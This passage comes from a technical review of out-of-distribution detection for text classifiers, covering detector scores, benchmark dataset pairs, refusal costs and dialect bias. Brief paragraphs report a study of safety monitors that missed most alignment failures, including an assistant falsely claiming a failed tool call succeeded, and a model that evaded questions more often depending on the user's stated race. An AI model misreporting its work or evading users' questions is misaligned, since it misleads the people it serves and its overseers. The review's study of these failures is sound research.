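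The paper's only test on text used BART, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned on MNLI sentence pairs. Detectors using confidence-type scores accepted as familiar 95% to 96% of pairs from SNLI, which come from image captions, and 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, which match questions with Wikipedia sentences. (The paper's main text gives a figure above 92% for QNLI.) These results are weak evidence about new meaning, because SNLI is a background shift with the same three labels as MNLI, and QNLI is a different task. If the classifier labels SNLI pairs correctly, its high confidence in them is justified.

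### An unseen section of the same newspaper

Suppose a classifier sorts a newspaper's articles into politics, business and sport, and the paper then starts a science section. One science article reports that ministers have approved money for a telescope. The same day, the business pages run a story about a football club's loan for a new stadium.

The classifier might give the telescope article a probability of 0.95 for politics, because it mentions ministers and a budget. It might give the stadium story 0.50 for business, 0.45 for sport and 0.05 for politics. A threshold of 0.6 on MSP would flag the stadium story, which is familiar, and accept the telescope article, which is new. The probabilities are reasonable estimates of which known section fits best.

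A distance score could fail in either of the ways described above. Training on three sections may leave the embedding with no feature that separates astronomy from government spending, as with the cats and dogs. Or the embedding may contain such a feature but give it too little weight. Say that it has 768 independent directions, and that science articles differ from familiar ones by three standard deviations along one of them. The same editors work on every section, so nothing else changes. The approximation used earlier for Mahalanobis distance gives

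$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{9}{2\sqrt{768+9}}\right)\approx 0.56.$$

An oracle that had learned the right direction from labelled science articles would compare two normal distributions three standard deviations apart, for an AUROC of $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2})\approx 0.98$. The developer could keep only that direction, but if the paper then added a recipe section that differed along a different direction, the reduced detector would do no better than chance on recipes.

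Results on real newspaper articles have been less extreme. In Uppaal and colleagues' study, distance scores on fine-tuned embeddings detected about half of the articles from new HuffPost categories. Features learned for known sections evidently help detect many new ones. The argument correctly implies that detectors will miss some new sections, but it can't be used to predict how many.

### Their verdict on the usual remedies

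Outlier exposure trains the classifier on auxiliary examples of unfamiliar data and penalises confidence about them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathrm{ID}}\,\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x),y)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathrm{outliers}}\,\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x'),u),$$

where $\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $u$ gives every known label the same probability. In an image experiment by Li and colleagues, this improved detection for most sets of new classes but not for handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers used in training. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes, such as blurred ones. A sentiment classifier trained to be unsure about everything except film reviews might likewise lose its ability to label book reviews.

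A detector can have a separate label for unfamiliar inputs so that it doesn't have to force them into known classes. Li and colleagues call this the most natural correction, but the added label worked only for inputs close to the outliers used in training. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The outliers generated by Abbas and colleagues have the same limitation.

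Hybrid scores combine features with confidence. A simple sum of standardised Mahalanobis distance and MSP improved texture detection for some models but brought no clear benefit on the other two datasets. Both components depend on the same features, so neither can compensate when those features overlap. This criticism applies less directly to GNOME, which also uses the pretrained embedding, but GNOME still has no method for identifying which directions matter.

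Ensembles treat disagreement between several models as a sign of unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited ID data the models would come to agree, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. This objection assumes that the ID data fully determine the models, but large networks could agree on all familiar inputs and still differ on unfamiliar ones.

Detection improved slowly as models grew. With the largest model they tested, pretrained on 142 million images, MSP's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 56%, compared with 77% for a much smaller network. Even the oracle had an error of more than 5% using the largest model's features, and the best real detector did considerably worse. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) updates this result with a newer benchmark and models of up to seven billion parameters. It tests 21 detectors on eight classifiers, and at the usual threshold every combination accepted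 most of the unfamiliar images.

Li and colleagues argue that the criticism also applies to generative models, which estimate $p(x\mid\mathrm{ID})$ directly. In their example, familiar and unfamiliar values follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with variance 1. The correct density model ranks values by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.855. A model whose mean is wrongly set far below 0 ranks lower values as more familiar and higher ones as less familiar, which raises the AUROC to 0.921. If the unfamiliar values had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model would score 0.079, while the correct one would still score 0.855. A better density model is therefore not always a better detector, but we can't know which errors would help unless we know where the unfamiliar data lie.

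Density also depends on how finely a model divides the data. A collection might have equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, spread over ten breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. A model that tracks breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a cat breed, so dogs look unfamiliar. A model with only two categories, cat and dog, would be better for a user who wants to detect other animals. Li and colleagues infer that a detector needs a representation coarse enough to ignore differences the user does not care about, and only the user can say which those are.

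### The reply that partial detection is useful

A score can help detect failures even if it doesn't measure exactly the right thing. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* with guard models, language models that classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They trained the guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, such as an assistant claiming that a failed function call had succeeded. Adding Mahalanobis and perplexity scores to the monitor raised the average share of these failures it caught from 39% to 45%. Replacing the guard model with one 20 times larger produced a smaller gain.

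The combined monitor still missed more than half of the failures. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that unfamiliar conversations can be harmless, so the extra scores may cause false alarms.

A distance score helps with some kinds of unfamiliar text but not others. Saghir chose features for a Qwen3-0.6B detector without labels from the task under test. The detector's AUROC was 0.777 for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and 0.818 for spam, but 0.431 for hateful tweets. In a separate diagnostic test, Saghir rescaled the unfamiliar points to match the spread of the familiar ones. This raised the AUROC for hateful tweets from 0.444 to 0.545 but lowered it for spam from 0.742 to 0.636. A developer without examples of the unfamiliar text could not know which case applied.

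Some apparent failures come from faulty tests. Balachandran, who discusses Li and colleagues' argument, investigated a detector that had an AUROC of 0.326 on office memos. The model had been trained on memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from training, the AUROC was 0.911. With four document classes properly held out, plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for a linear classifier with labels. The gap that Li and colleagues describe was present in every case but fairly small. However, for one held-out newsgroup, the labelled classifier did well while every detector was near chance.

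*OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* argues that these detectors' scores measure how well the training data cover an input, and that a network needs such coverage to predict reliably. It therefore proposes using the scores instead to warn of changes in familiar material that make the network less accurate. In a case study on finding polyps in medical images, this use cut the expected cost per patient by more than 40%. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) goes further and drops "out-of-distribution" as a target. It recommends judging a monitor by whether it rejects the model's wrong predictions, which researchers can check on labelled data.

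### The reply that a stated target makes the question answerable

The missing term in Bayes' rule is $p(x\mid\mathrm{OOD})$, and a developer can supply it by saying what the detector should find. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, accept that density alone fails but defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method. A classifier trained on equal numbers of familiar and target examples estimates the same ratio, because its ideal output is

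$$\frac{p(x\mid\mathrm{ID})}{p(x\mid\mathrm{ID})+p(x\mid\mathrm{OOD})}.$$

Learning theory also supports restricting the target, because the general task has no solution but some narrower versions do. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that detection is learnable only if the possible distributions meet certain conditions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that perfect detection is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, and that some cases remain unlearnable even without overlap. It also identifies learnable cases and gives an algorithm for each.

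Long and colleagues suggest using the training labels to decide what a detector should detect. A test would then include only differences that those labels make a model sensitive to. This makes the test fair to the detector, but it may leave out what the user needs to detect. In the earlier example of a classifier with one label for sport, it may leave out the first rugby article.

Another option is to give the detector examples of the target. Hofmann and colleagues designed their text detector to work with however many auxiliary outliers a developer has, including none. The newspaper in the example above could collect science articles before opening its new section. But these would have to come from other publications, and a classifier might learn to recognise those publications' style instead of science. It could then miss the newspaper's own science articles, which share the house style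 of its other sections.

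## Whether a change of domain or style alone should be flagged

A developer must decide whether a detector should flag a book review sent to a film-review classifier, when the classifier could simply label it. Researchers disagree, so they can read the same result in opposite ways. For example, perplexity separates Yelp reviews from SST-2 film reviews with an AUROC of 0.987. That is nearly perfect if the system should refuse Yelp reviews, but if it should label them, the ideal AUROC is 0.5 and most of the flags are false alarms.

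### The case for answering

Flagging an input as unfamiliar only because its appearance has changed contradicts the main goal of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) make this argument about images in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In one of their tests, a system learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single source. It should accept chest X-rays from other hospitals, since a different machine does not change the diagnosis, but reject bone X-rays and everyday photographs as out-of-distribution.

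Their score, SEM, tries to remove the influence of style:

$$\mathrm{SEM}(x)=\log\frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)}.$$

Here $x$ stands for the features in the network's top layer, which mix meaning and style, and $x_n$ stands for simple statistics of its first layer, which mostly reflect style. If meaning and style are independent, style cancels out, as the background does in Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio.

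Later image research often takes the same position. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) counts a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution because the right label is still "dog". *ClusterMine* describes the ideal detector as sensitive to semantic shift and robust to covariate shift. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* calls for models that generalise under covariate shift and reject inputs with semantic shift.

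### The case for refusing

Chen and colleagues defend refusal as a precaution against falling accuracy, but they report accuracy only on in-distribution test sets, so their experiments do not show how much accuracy fell on the shifted texts. The same is true of Duan and colleagues, who proposed BARLE.

Duan and colleagues also give the example of a manufacturer that uses a sentiment classifier to find out what customers think of a product, when some of the reviews are about shipping or customer service. The classifier may correctly label a complaint about late delivery as negative and still mislead the company about the product. A flag would help here because the text is irrelevant, whether or not the label is right.

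They add that background shift is the more common problem, and they cite Arora and colleagues as saying that semantic shift is rare in practice. But Arora and colleagues describe semantic shifts as "commonly occurring". The inputs they call rare are those intended for a different task, which is why they exclude task shift. Neither paper measured how often each kind of shift occurs.

### What happened to accuracy

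Arora and colleagues measured accuracy on shifted text. The table gives the accuracy of their RoBERTa classifiers on the familiar and the shifted dataset. The last column shows how well a classifier trained on the shifted dataset performed on it.

| Trained on → tested on | Familiar text | Shifted text | Change, points | Classifier trained on the shifted dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDB | 93.8% | 92.0% | −1.8 | 95.5% |
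| SST-2 → Yelp | 93.8% | 94.4% | +0.6 | 98.2% |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 95.5% | 89.2% | −6.3 | 93.8% |
| IMDB → Yelp | 95.5% | 95.4% | −0.1 | 98.2% |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 98.2% | 88.9% | −9.3 | 93.8% |
| Yelp → IMDB | 98.2% | 93.2% | −5.0 | 95.5% |
| SNLI → RTE | 90.1% | 67.5% | −22.6 | 75.1% |
| SNLI → MNLI | 90.1% | 77.9% | −12.2 | 84.8% |
| RTE → SNLI | 75.1% | 82.0% | +6.9 | 90.1% |
| RTE → MNLI | 75.1% | 77.3% | +2.2 | 84.8% |
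| MNLI → SNLI | 84.8% | 80.4% | −4.4 | 90.1% |
| MNLI → RTE | 84.8% | 76.5% | −8.3 | 75.1% |

Accuracy fell in nine of the 12 cases, by an average of five points over all 12. These results give both sides some support, but the changes partly reflect how hard each dataset is. The SNLI classifier lost 22.6 points on RTE, but even the classifier trained on RTE reached only 75.1%, so the shortfall from training on other text was 7.6 points. On Yelp, accuracy rose by 0.6 points but was still 3.8 points below that of a classifier trained on Yelp. This shortfall matters to a developer who is considering training a new classifier, but the choice between answering and refusing should depend on the error rate itself, which was 5.6% on Yelp and 32.5% on RTE.

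Changes of genre within MNLI reduced accuracy less. Over 20 pairs of genres, the largest fall was 6.4 points and the largest rise was 5.3. Perplexity had its highest AUROC, 0.927, when the classifier was trained on travel writing and the unfamiliar text was telephone conversation. The classifier still labelled the telephone conversation with 82% accuracy.

Perplexity is a poor guide to whether a shift harms the classifier. Across the 12 pairs in the table, the fall in accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.20 with perplexity's AUROC and 0.83 with MSP's. The sample is small and the pairs overlap, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Arora and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated classifier is also confident about the shifted texts that it labels correctly. MSP therefore does poorly on background shift partly because the classifier was coping with it, so adapting the classifier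 may be more useful than detection when only the background changes.

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) reports that no modern image detector beats MSP at detecting the classifier's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. It also shows that a harmless change can affect a detector's score. Zooming a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's label unchanged but lowered the photograph's ranking under two newer scores by 38% and 40%.

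### The cost of each policy

The two extreme cases, SST-2 with Yelp and SNLI with RTE, show how the better policy depends on the error rate. Suppose 1,000 texts arrive, 100 of them shifted, and a perplexity detector flags 95% of the shifted ones. Arora and colleagues found that at that setting the detector also flagged 5.2% of the SST-2 reviews and 19.1% of the SNLI pairs. Suppose also that the penalty is 1 for a refusal, 8 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct label, and that within each dataset the classifier is as accurate on flagged texts as on the rest.

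| | SST-2 and Yelp | SNLI and RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar texts flagged | 47 | 172 |
| Shifted texts flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Error rate on flagged texts | 5.8% | 17.9% |
| Error rate on unflagged texts | 6.2% | 10.1% |
| Wrong labels if the system answers everything | 61 | 122 |
| Wrong labels if it refuses flagged texts | 53 | 74 |
| **Cost of answering everything** | **491** | **973** |
| **Cost of refusing flagged texts** | **567** | **857** |

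Refusing the texts the detector flags does less harm than answering everything for the sentence pairs, but not for the reviews. With the reviews, the system refuses about 17 texts for each wrong label it avoids, so using the detector is better than answering everything only if a wrong label is more than 17 times as harmful as a refusal. But if wrong labels are that harmful, refusing every text would be better still, because the classifier makes slightly more mistakes on film reviews than on Yelp reviews. The detector is therefore not worth using on the reviews, however harmful a wrong label is compared with a refusal.

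For the sentence pairs, refusing only the flagged texts is the best policy when a wrong label is about six to ten times as bad as a refusal. The system should answer everything below that range and refuse everything above it. Nearly two thirds of the flagged pairs are familiar, and reducing these false alarms would widen the range.

The assumption about accuracy within each dataset may understate the detector's benefit. If oddly worded film reviews are harder to classify, flagging them avoids more errors than the table shows.

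### Dialect and register

More recent measurements on language models also range from slight losses to near-total failure. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used grammatical rules to rewrite test questions in six English dialects without changing the answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 85.8% in African American English and 84.6% in Singaporean English. Two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, lost 2.8 to 5.6 points in these dialects.

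Pan and colleagues also report much larger drops, of up to about 20%, but only on questions the model had answered correctly in standard English. Accuracy on those questions starts at 100%, so even random changes of answer look like a loss. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gemma 2B lost 21.6 points by this measure in Singaporean English, while its overall accuracy stayed at 34.1%.

The altered answers are still a problem for the person asking. When "can you drive with a beer in Texas" became "can y'all drive with a beer in Texas", GPT-4o-mini's answer changed from a correct "no" to "yes". The models tested are small or older, and Pan and colleagues caution that newer and larger ones may behave differently.

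Under the assumptions above, refusing Singaporean English while answering standard English would make sense only if a wrong answer were about 6.5 to 8 times as bad as a refusal. The case for refusing is much stronger for the dialect of Mainz, Germany. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) found that language models defined the dialect's words correctly only 4% of the time on average, compared with 87% for English words.

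A text's register, or level of formality, can matter as much as its dialect. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026), one classifier for distinguishing AI-written from human text, set to a false-alarm rate of 1%, labelled 40% of formal essays by native English speakers as AI-written. It had learned to associate predictable wording with AI, and careful formal prose is also predictable.

### Whose writing gets flagged

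A policy of refusing unusual text may do the most harm to people whose writing is rare in the training data. *FairOD* (2020) describes this problem for outlier detectors in general, which can flag members of a group merely because the group is a statistical minority. An acceptable overall false-alarm rate can hide this problem. Suppose 4% of familiar texts are in a minority dialect, and a detector flags half of those but only 5% of familiar texts overall. Writers of the dialect then receive 40% of the false alarms, while everyone else has a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

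Pan and colleagues again provide the closest measurement to this scenario. They found that rewriting questions in a dialect substantially raised the questions' perplexity, most of all for Singaporean English. A perplexity detector fitted to standard English would therefore tend to flag the rewritten questions, but Pan and colleagues did not test a detector, so the size of the effect is unknown.

There is more evidence about classifiers with other purposes. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Part of the bias came from the training labels, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its probable dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found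 that emotion classifiers wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in African American English as in General American English. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the block list used to clean C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, removed a disproportionate amount of African American writing. Such filtering would also make the dialect more unusual to models trained on the remaining text.

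The effect is not universal. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Gemma-3 evaded the question without openly refusing it for 5.3% of prompts in African American English and 4.3% of control prompts. The rates were higher when the user's profile stated their race, at 28.6% for Black users and 20.0% for white users. Smirnov's detector of AI-written text over-flagged formal prose, while *BAID* (2025) found that detectors did worst on dialectal and informal English.

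A classifier that answers on every input can also harm minority groups. Arora and colleagues cite a standard classifier of toxic comments. When comments were grouped by the demographic identity they mention, its accuracy on the worst-served group was 34.2% lower than on average. They suggest that a detector could recognise such comments and have the system treat them differently, for example by sending them to a person. They also warn that someone could use the same detector to discriminate.

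### What would settle the question for one system

An operator can settle the matter by measuring the classifier's error rate on flagged texts, $e_f$, and on unflagged texts, $e_u$. If a refusal costs $r$ and a wrong label costs $w$, refusing only the flagged texts is the best policy when

$$e_u<\frac{r}{w}<e_f.$$

The system should answer everything if $r/w$ is above the error rates for both flagged and unflagged texts, and refuse everything if it is below both. If flagged texts have no higher error rate than unflagged ones, the flag is useless for deciding which texts to refuse, however well it separates the two datasets.

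Estimating the error rates requires checking a random sample of each group by hand. In a sample of 200 flagged texts, an error rate near 30% has a standard error of about three percentage points. Separate samples for each important source or dialect would show whether the same flag covers both writing the classifier handles well and writing it handles badly. The harm from a refusal depends on the use. Sending a film review to an editor may take a minute of the editor's time, whereas leaving a patient without an answer could do more harm than many wrong labels on reviews.

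## Dataset pairs that make detection trivially easy

Researchers usually don't have the texts that a system receives in use, which its operator could test a detector on. Instead, they treat one public dataset as familiar text and another as unfamiliar text, and measure how well a score separates the two. The result depends on how the datasets differ, and many popular pairs differ so obviously that a program could tell them apart by counting words.

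### How the common test came about

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained sentiment classifiers on SST-2 film reviews and tested the classifiers' confidence on five other datasets: newsgroup posts, image captions, the English half of a translation dataset, and two entailment datasets, RTE and SNLI, with each premise and hypothesis joined into one text. They chose texts made for other tasks because they believed a model should label a shifted text if it can and abstain only if no known label fits. For the same reason, they used IMDB reviews to test whether the SST-2 classifier still worked, not to test detection.

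Zhou, Liu and Chen extended this test in 2021 because text research had no established benchmark. They paired each of four ID datasets with OOD texts from every dataset made for a different task, which gave 26 pairs. They required that no OOD text belong to an ID class, and checked this by reading label descriptions and sample texts. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, adopted the benchmark, citing the lack of consensus on which one to use. They tested more than 51,000 configurations, varying the model, the random seed and the length of training. The repetition makes the averages more stable but adds no new kind of unfamiliar text.

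The rule ensures that the OOD texts have no correct label among the known ones, but it doesn't limit how else they may differ, and scores are much higher when they come from other tasks. With the margin loss and Mahalanobis distance, Zhou, Liu and Chen reached an average AUROC of 0.989 when newsgroup posts were the ID data and the OOD texts came from other tasks. When they held out one newsgroup instead, the same method reached 0.785. For questions classified by answer type, the figures were 0.993 and 0.766. The perfect scores that Uppaal and colleagues report for pretrained embeddings also come from cross-task pairs.

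### What gives the pairs away

Many of these datasets show traces of how they were collected or processed. The common version of SST-2 is all in lower case, with a space before each full stop, while IMDB reviews have ordinary capitals and often contain leftover HTML tags. Newsgroup posts may begin with lines giving the sender and subject, unless researchers remove them. TREC-10 consists of questions, so most of its texts end in a question mark. Image captions tend to open with phrases such as "A man in a blue shirt". An entailment pair consists of two passages, and the second often repeats words from the first.

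Length is the easiest cue to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that it can separate IMDB reviews, with their average of 230 tokens, from SST-2 reviews, with 19. A detector based on nothing else could use the score

$$S_{\mathrm{len}}(x)=-\left(\frac{\ln T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\ln T$ in the ID data. This is the Mahalanobis distance with a single direction, and a developer can fit it without any OOD examples.

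Suppose that $\ln T$ follows a normal curve in both datasets. A median of 180 tokens with $\sigma=0.7$ for IMDB, and a median of 16.8 with $\sigma=0.5$ for SST-2, reproduce the two averages. At the usual threshold, the detector then works as follows:

| ID data | Lengths accepted | OOD texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 7 to 44 tokens | about 2% of IMDB reviews |
| IMDB | 46 to 709 tokens | about 2% of SST-2 reviews |

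When Chen and colleagues tested the same two pairs, perplexity and the fine-tuned Mahalanobis distance both missed more reviews than this token counter would, and the pretrained embedding missed only slightly fewer. But the token counter fitted to SST-2 would accept any 20-token recipe or refund request.

A detector that used only text length would be close to useless on new categories from the same news site. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023), Baran and colleagues report that HuffPost headlines average 9.95 words in the known categories and 9.77 in the new ones. But holding out categories from a single dataset does not always remove the difference in length. In their version of 20 Newsgroups, posts about politics average 407 words, compared with 219 for posts about computers.

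### Measuring how separable two datasets are

Arora and colleagues used a logistic regression on a bag of words as an oracle to measure the word cues in their pairs. This model multiplies each word's count by a learned weight and adds up the results, ignoring word order. Since longer texts have higher counts, it can also detect length. They trained it on 80% of the test texts and measured its AUROC on the rest.

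| Pairs | Oracle, AUROC |
|---|---|
| Six pairs of review datasets | 0.998–1.000 |
| Six pairs of entailment datasets | 0.967–0.998 |
| Twenty pairs of genres within MNLI | 0.927–0.994 |
| DBPedia, four known classes and ten new ones | 0.996 |
| HuffPost, five known categories and 36 new ones | 0.720 |
| IMDB reviews and copies edited to reverse the verdict | 0.775 |

Word counts almost completely separated the two datasets in all 12 of the main background pairs. They also separated the known and new classes of DBPedia, although all its texts come from Wikipedia. Articles about villages and companies use different stock phrases, so holding out classes does not by itself remove word cues. Some of these cues are legitimate, since the word "species" is a surface feature but also good evidence that an article is not about a company. A high oracle score shows that words separate the groups, but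 not whether those words are legitimate evidence, which requires looking at them.

The score also doesn't show that a detector used the cue. The oracle learns from labelled OOD texts which words mark the other dataset, but a detector fitted only to ID text has no such information. For SST-2 and Yelp, the oracle had an AUROC of 0.998, while MSP had 0.575. In a more extreme case from Hendrycks and colleagues, the confidence of a sentiment classifier that was itself a bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 0.17 on newsgroup posts. The classifier was usually more confident on the posts than on film reviews, even though posts about motorcycles and computer hardware contain plenty of words that film reviews lack. RoBERTa's confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 in the same test.

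A low oracle score is equally hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues intended the oracle to estimate the best possible detection, but on the HuffPost categories MSP scored 0.789 and the oracle only 0.720. The oracle had to learn how much each word matters from the headlines alone, whereas RoBERTa had already learned from pretraining that "goalkeeper" and "striker" are related. Some pairs may therefore contain strong cues that a word-counting oracle misses.

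To show that a detector relies on a cue, a researcher has to change the cue and see whether the score changes. Baran and colleagues did something like this with word order by replacing each HuffPost headline with the same number of words drawn at random from its category. A person would reject the resulting gibberish, but when the words came from known categories, the best of eight detectors had an AUROC of only 0.676 and MSP had 0.590. When the words came from new categories, the figures were 0.887 and 0.805, higher than for the real headlines from those categories (0.801 and 0.742). The detectors evidently depended much more on which words a text contained than on whether they formed a sentence.

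The evidence that detectors rely on length is less direct, because in the probing experiment by Chen and colleagues, other information faded along with length as detection got worse.

### Scores and rankings that change with the pair

The scrambled headlines were part of a larger comparison by Baran and colleagues, who fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on each ID dataset and applied eight existing detectors. For the HuffPost classifier, they sorted the OOD data by intuitive similarity. The near sets were new HuffPost categories and tweets, the far sets were three collections of reviews, and the "distinct" set contained texts in other languages. They also tested semantic shifts between newsgroup topics and background shifts between review datasets.

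The table gives AUROC for four of the eight detectors on some of the dataset pairs. GradNorm uses the size of the gradient in the classification layer, which indicates how much a text would change that layer in a training step. ViM combines the embedding with the classifier's raw label scores.

| ID → OOD | MSP | GradNorm | Nearest neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost → new categories | 0.742 | 0.772 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
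| HuffPost → tweets | 0.748 | 0.818 | 0.929 | 0.892 |
| HuffPost → IMDB | 0.966 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.906 |
| HuffPost → other languages | 0.951 | 0.978 | 0.996 | 0.981 |
| Computer posts → sports posts | 0.898 | 0.941 | 0.957 | 0.977 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 0.760 | 0.662 | 0.975 | 0.984 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 0.757 | 0.613 | 0.878 | 0.801 |

With the same HuffPost classifier, MSP looks mediocre at detecting new categories and good at detecting IMDB reviews. The ranking of the methods also changes. GradNorm beat MSP on all six pairs of newsgroup topics and lost to it on all six pairs of review datasets. ViM was the best of the eight methods on every newsgroup pair, but only seventh on IMDB reviews when the classifier was trained on headlines. Baran and colleagues suspect that ViM has trouble when a model trained on short texts is tested on long ones. Its weak results with SST-2 as the ID data fit this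 explanation, as does its strong result in the opposite direction (0.973 for IMDB → SST-2). A difference in length can therefore make a pair harder for some detectors even when counting tokens is enough to separate the two datasets.

Even tests that draw their new classes from the same dataset vary widely in difficulty. Nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.953 and 0.976 on the newsgroup pairs, while Zhou, Liu and Chen reached 0.785 with another method on the same collection. Besides using different methods, the two studies divided the newsgroups differently. Baran and colleagues separated whole subject areas, such as computers and sports, whereas Zhou, Liu and Chen held out a single newsgroup, so the most similar groups could remain among the known classes.

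*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) found the same instability with images. It compared MSP, Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, a refinement of MSP, on 16 pairs of image datasets under identical conditions. Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 pairs and a lower one on four, so a paper that reported only those four would have ranked ODIN first. With a tenth of the training data, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on only three pairs. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix being hard to estimate from few examples.

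Tajwar and colleagues also built two artificial datasets that reverse the ranking of MSP and distance to the nearest training point, although the classifier labels every familiar point correctly in both. In the first, the unfamiliar points lie far from both the familiar points and the boundary between the classes. The classifier is very confident about them, so MSP has an AUROC of 0, while the distance score has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the unfamiliar points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray familiar points. MSP's AUROC rises to 1, and the distance score's falls to 0.325. The researchers conclude that OOD detection is too broad a problem to have a single best method.

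### The pairs in recent papers

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 still include very easy pairs but also report harder ones. Barkley and colleagues and Abbas and colleagues, for example, each combined cross-task pairs with tests within a single collection. These papers are too few to establish how common this practice is, but they show how much an average can depend on the mix of easy and hard pairs.

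Hofmann and colleagues' paper is useful here because it lists every pair separately. The OOD texts for their BBC-trained summariser came from two news sources and two sources of informal writing. The table compares the FPR95 of their method, AP-OOD, with that of Deep SVDD, the earlier method with the best average, using scores computed from the input text.

| OOD texts | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
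| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 74.2% | 12.9% |
| Newsroom (38 news publications) | 36.1% | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Chat dialogues | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **27.8%** | **4.7%** |

Almost 99% of AP-OOD's average improvement comes from the two news datasets. The Reddit posts and dialogues were so easy that the earlier method made almost no errors on them, and a test using only those two sets would have made AP-OOD seem no better. The improvement would have looked twice as large on the news datasets alone.

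In translation experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, the ranking of detection methods changed greatly between far datasets. One baseline, which measures how uncertain the translation system is about each word it produces, was the best of six output-based methods at detecting passages from the Koran (AUROC 0.860) but the worst at detecting medical texts (0.505). Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well results on particular datasets indicate a general ability to detect unfamiliar text, since most plausible inputs remain untested.

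### The case for testing on distant text

Arora and colleagues object to cross-task pairs because users usually know what a system is for. This objection is weaker where no user chooses the system for each text. Baran and colleagues describe a document-processing platform that classifies ordinary documents automatically and sends unusual ones to a person. If nobody has checked that each document suits the classifier, some may be unrelated to its task, like a recipe sent to a news summariser.

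A surface cue is acceptable for this purpose. The operator of a summariser can use a detector that recognises recipes by their ingredient lists, as long as the recipes that arrive have such lists.

Easy pairs can also expose bad detectors. With SST-2 as the ID data, Zhou, Liu and Chen found that MSP missed 61% of texts from other tasks, compared with 18% for Mahalanobis distance and less than 1% after they added the margin loss. A detector that accepts most image captions and newsgroup posts as film reviews is unsuitable for screening documents, however well it detects new meanings.

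But a single distant dataset is a poor test even of this ability. The token counter fitted to SST-2 would detect nearly all texts as long as IMDB reviews, whatever their source, but would probably accept most image captions, because captions, like SST-2 reviews, are usually one short sentence.

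## Building tests that match domain and style

To test whether a detector responds to new meaning, researchers need familiar and unfamiliar texts that share a source, a length and a style. A high score then can't come from differences in any of the three.

### Classes held out of one collection

The easiest way to build such a test is to train the classifier on some classes of a labelled collection and treat the rest as unfamiliar, which requires no new writing or labelling. HuffPost's NewsCategory suits this well because its articles all come from one publisher and span about 40 categories. AGNews has only four classes, so holding out one class at a time gives four tests. In 20 Newsgroups, each group has its own regular posters, so the writers change along with the topic.

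Holding out classes changes the training set, so anyone who wants to test an existing classifier this way has to retrain it. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) make this point for images in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, object that held-out classes form a few coherent groups that differ substantially from the known ones, whereas people who only partly know what an assistant can do send it all kinds of requests.

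### Requests that an assistant does not support

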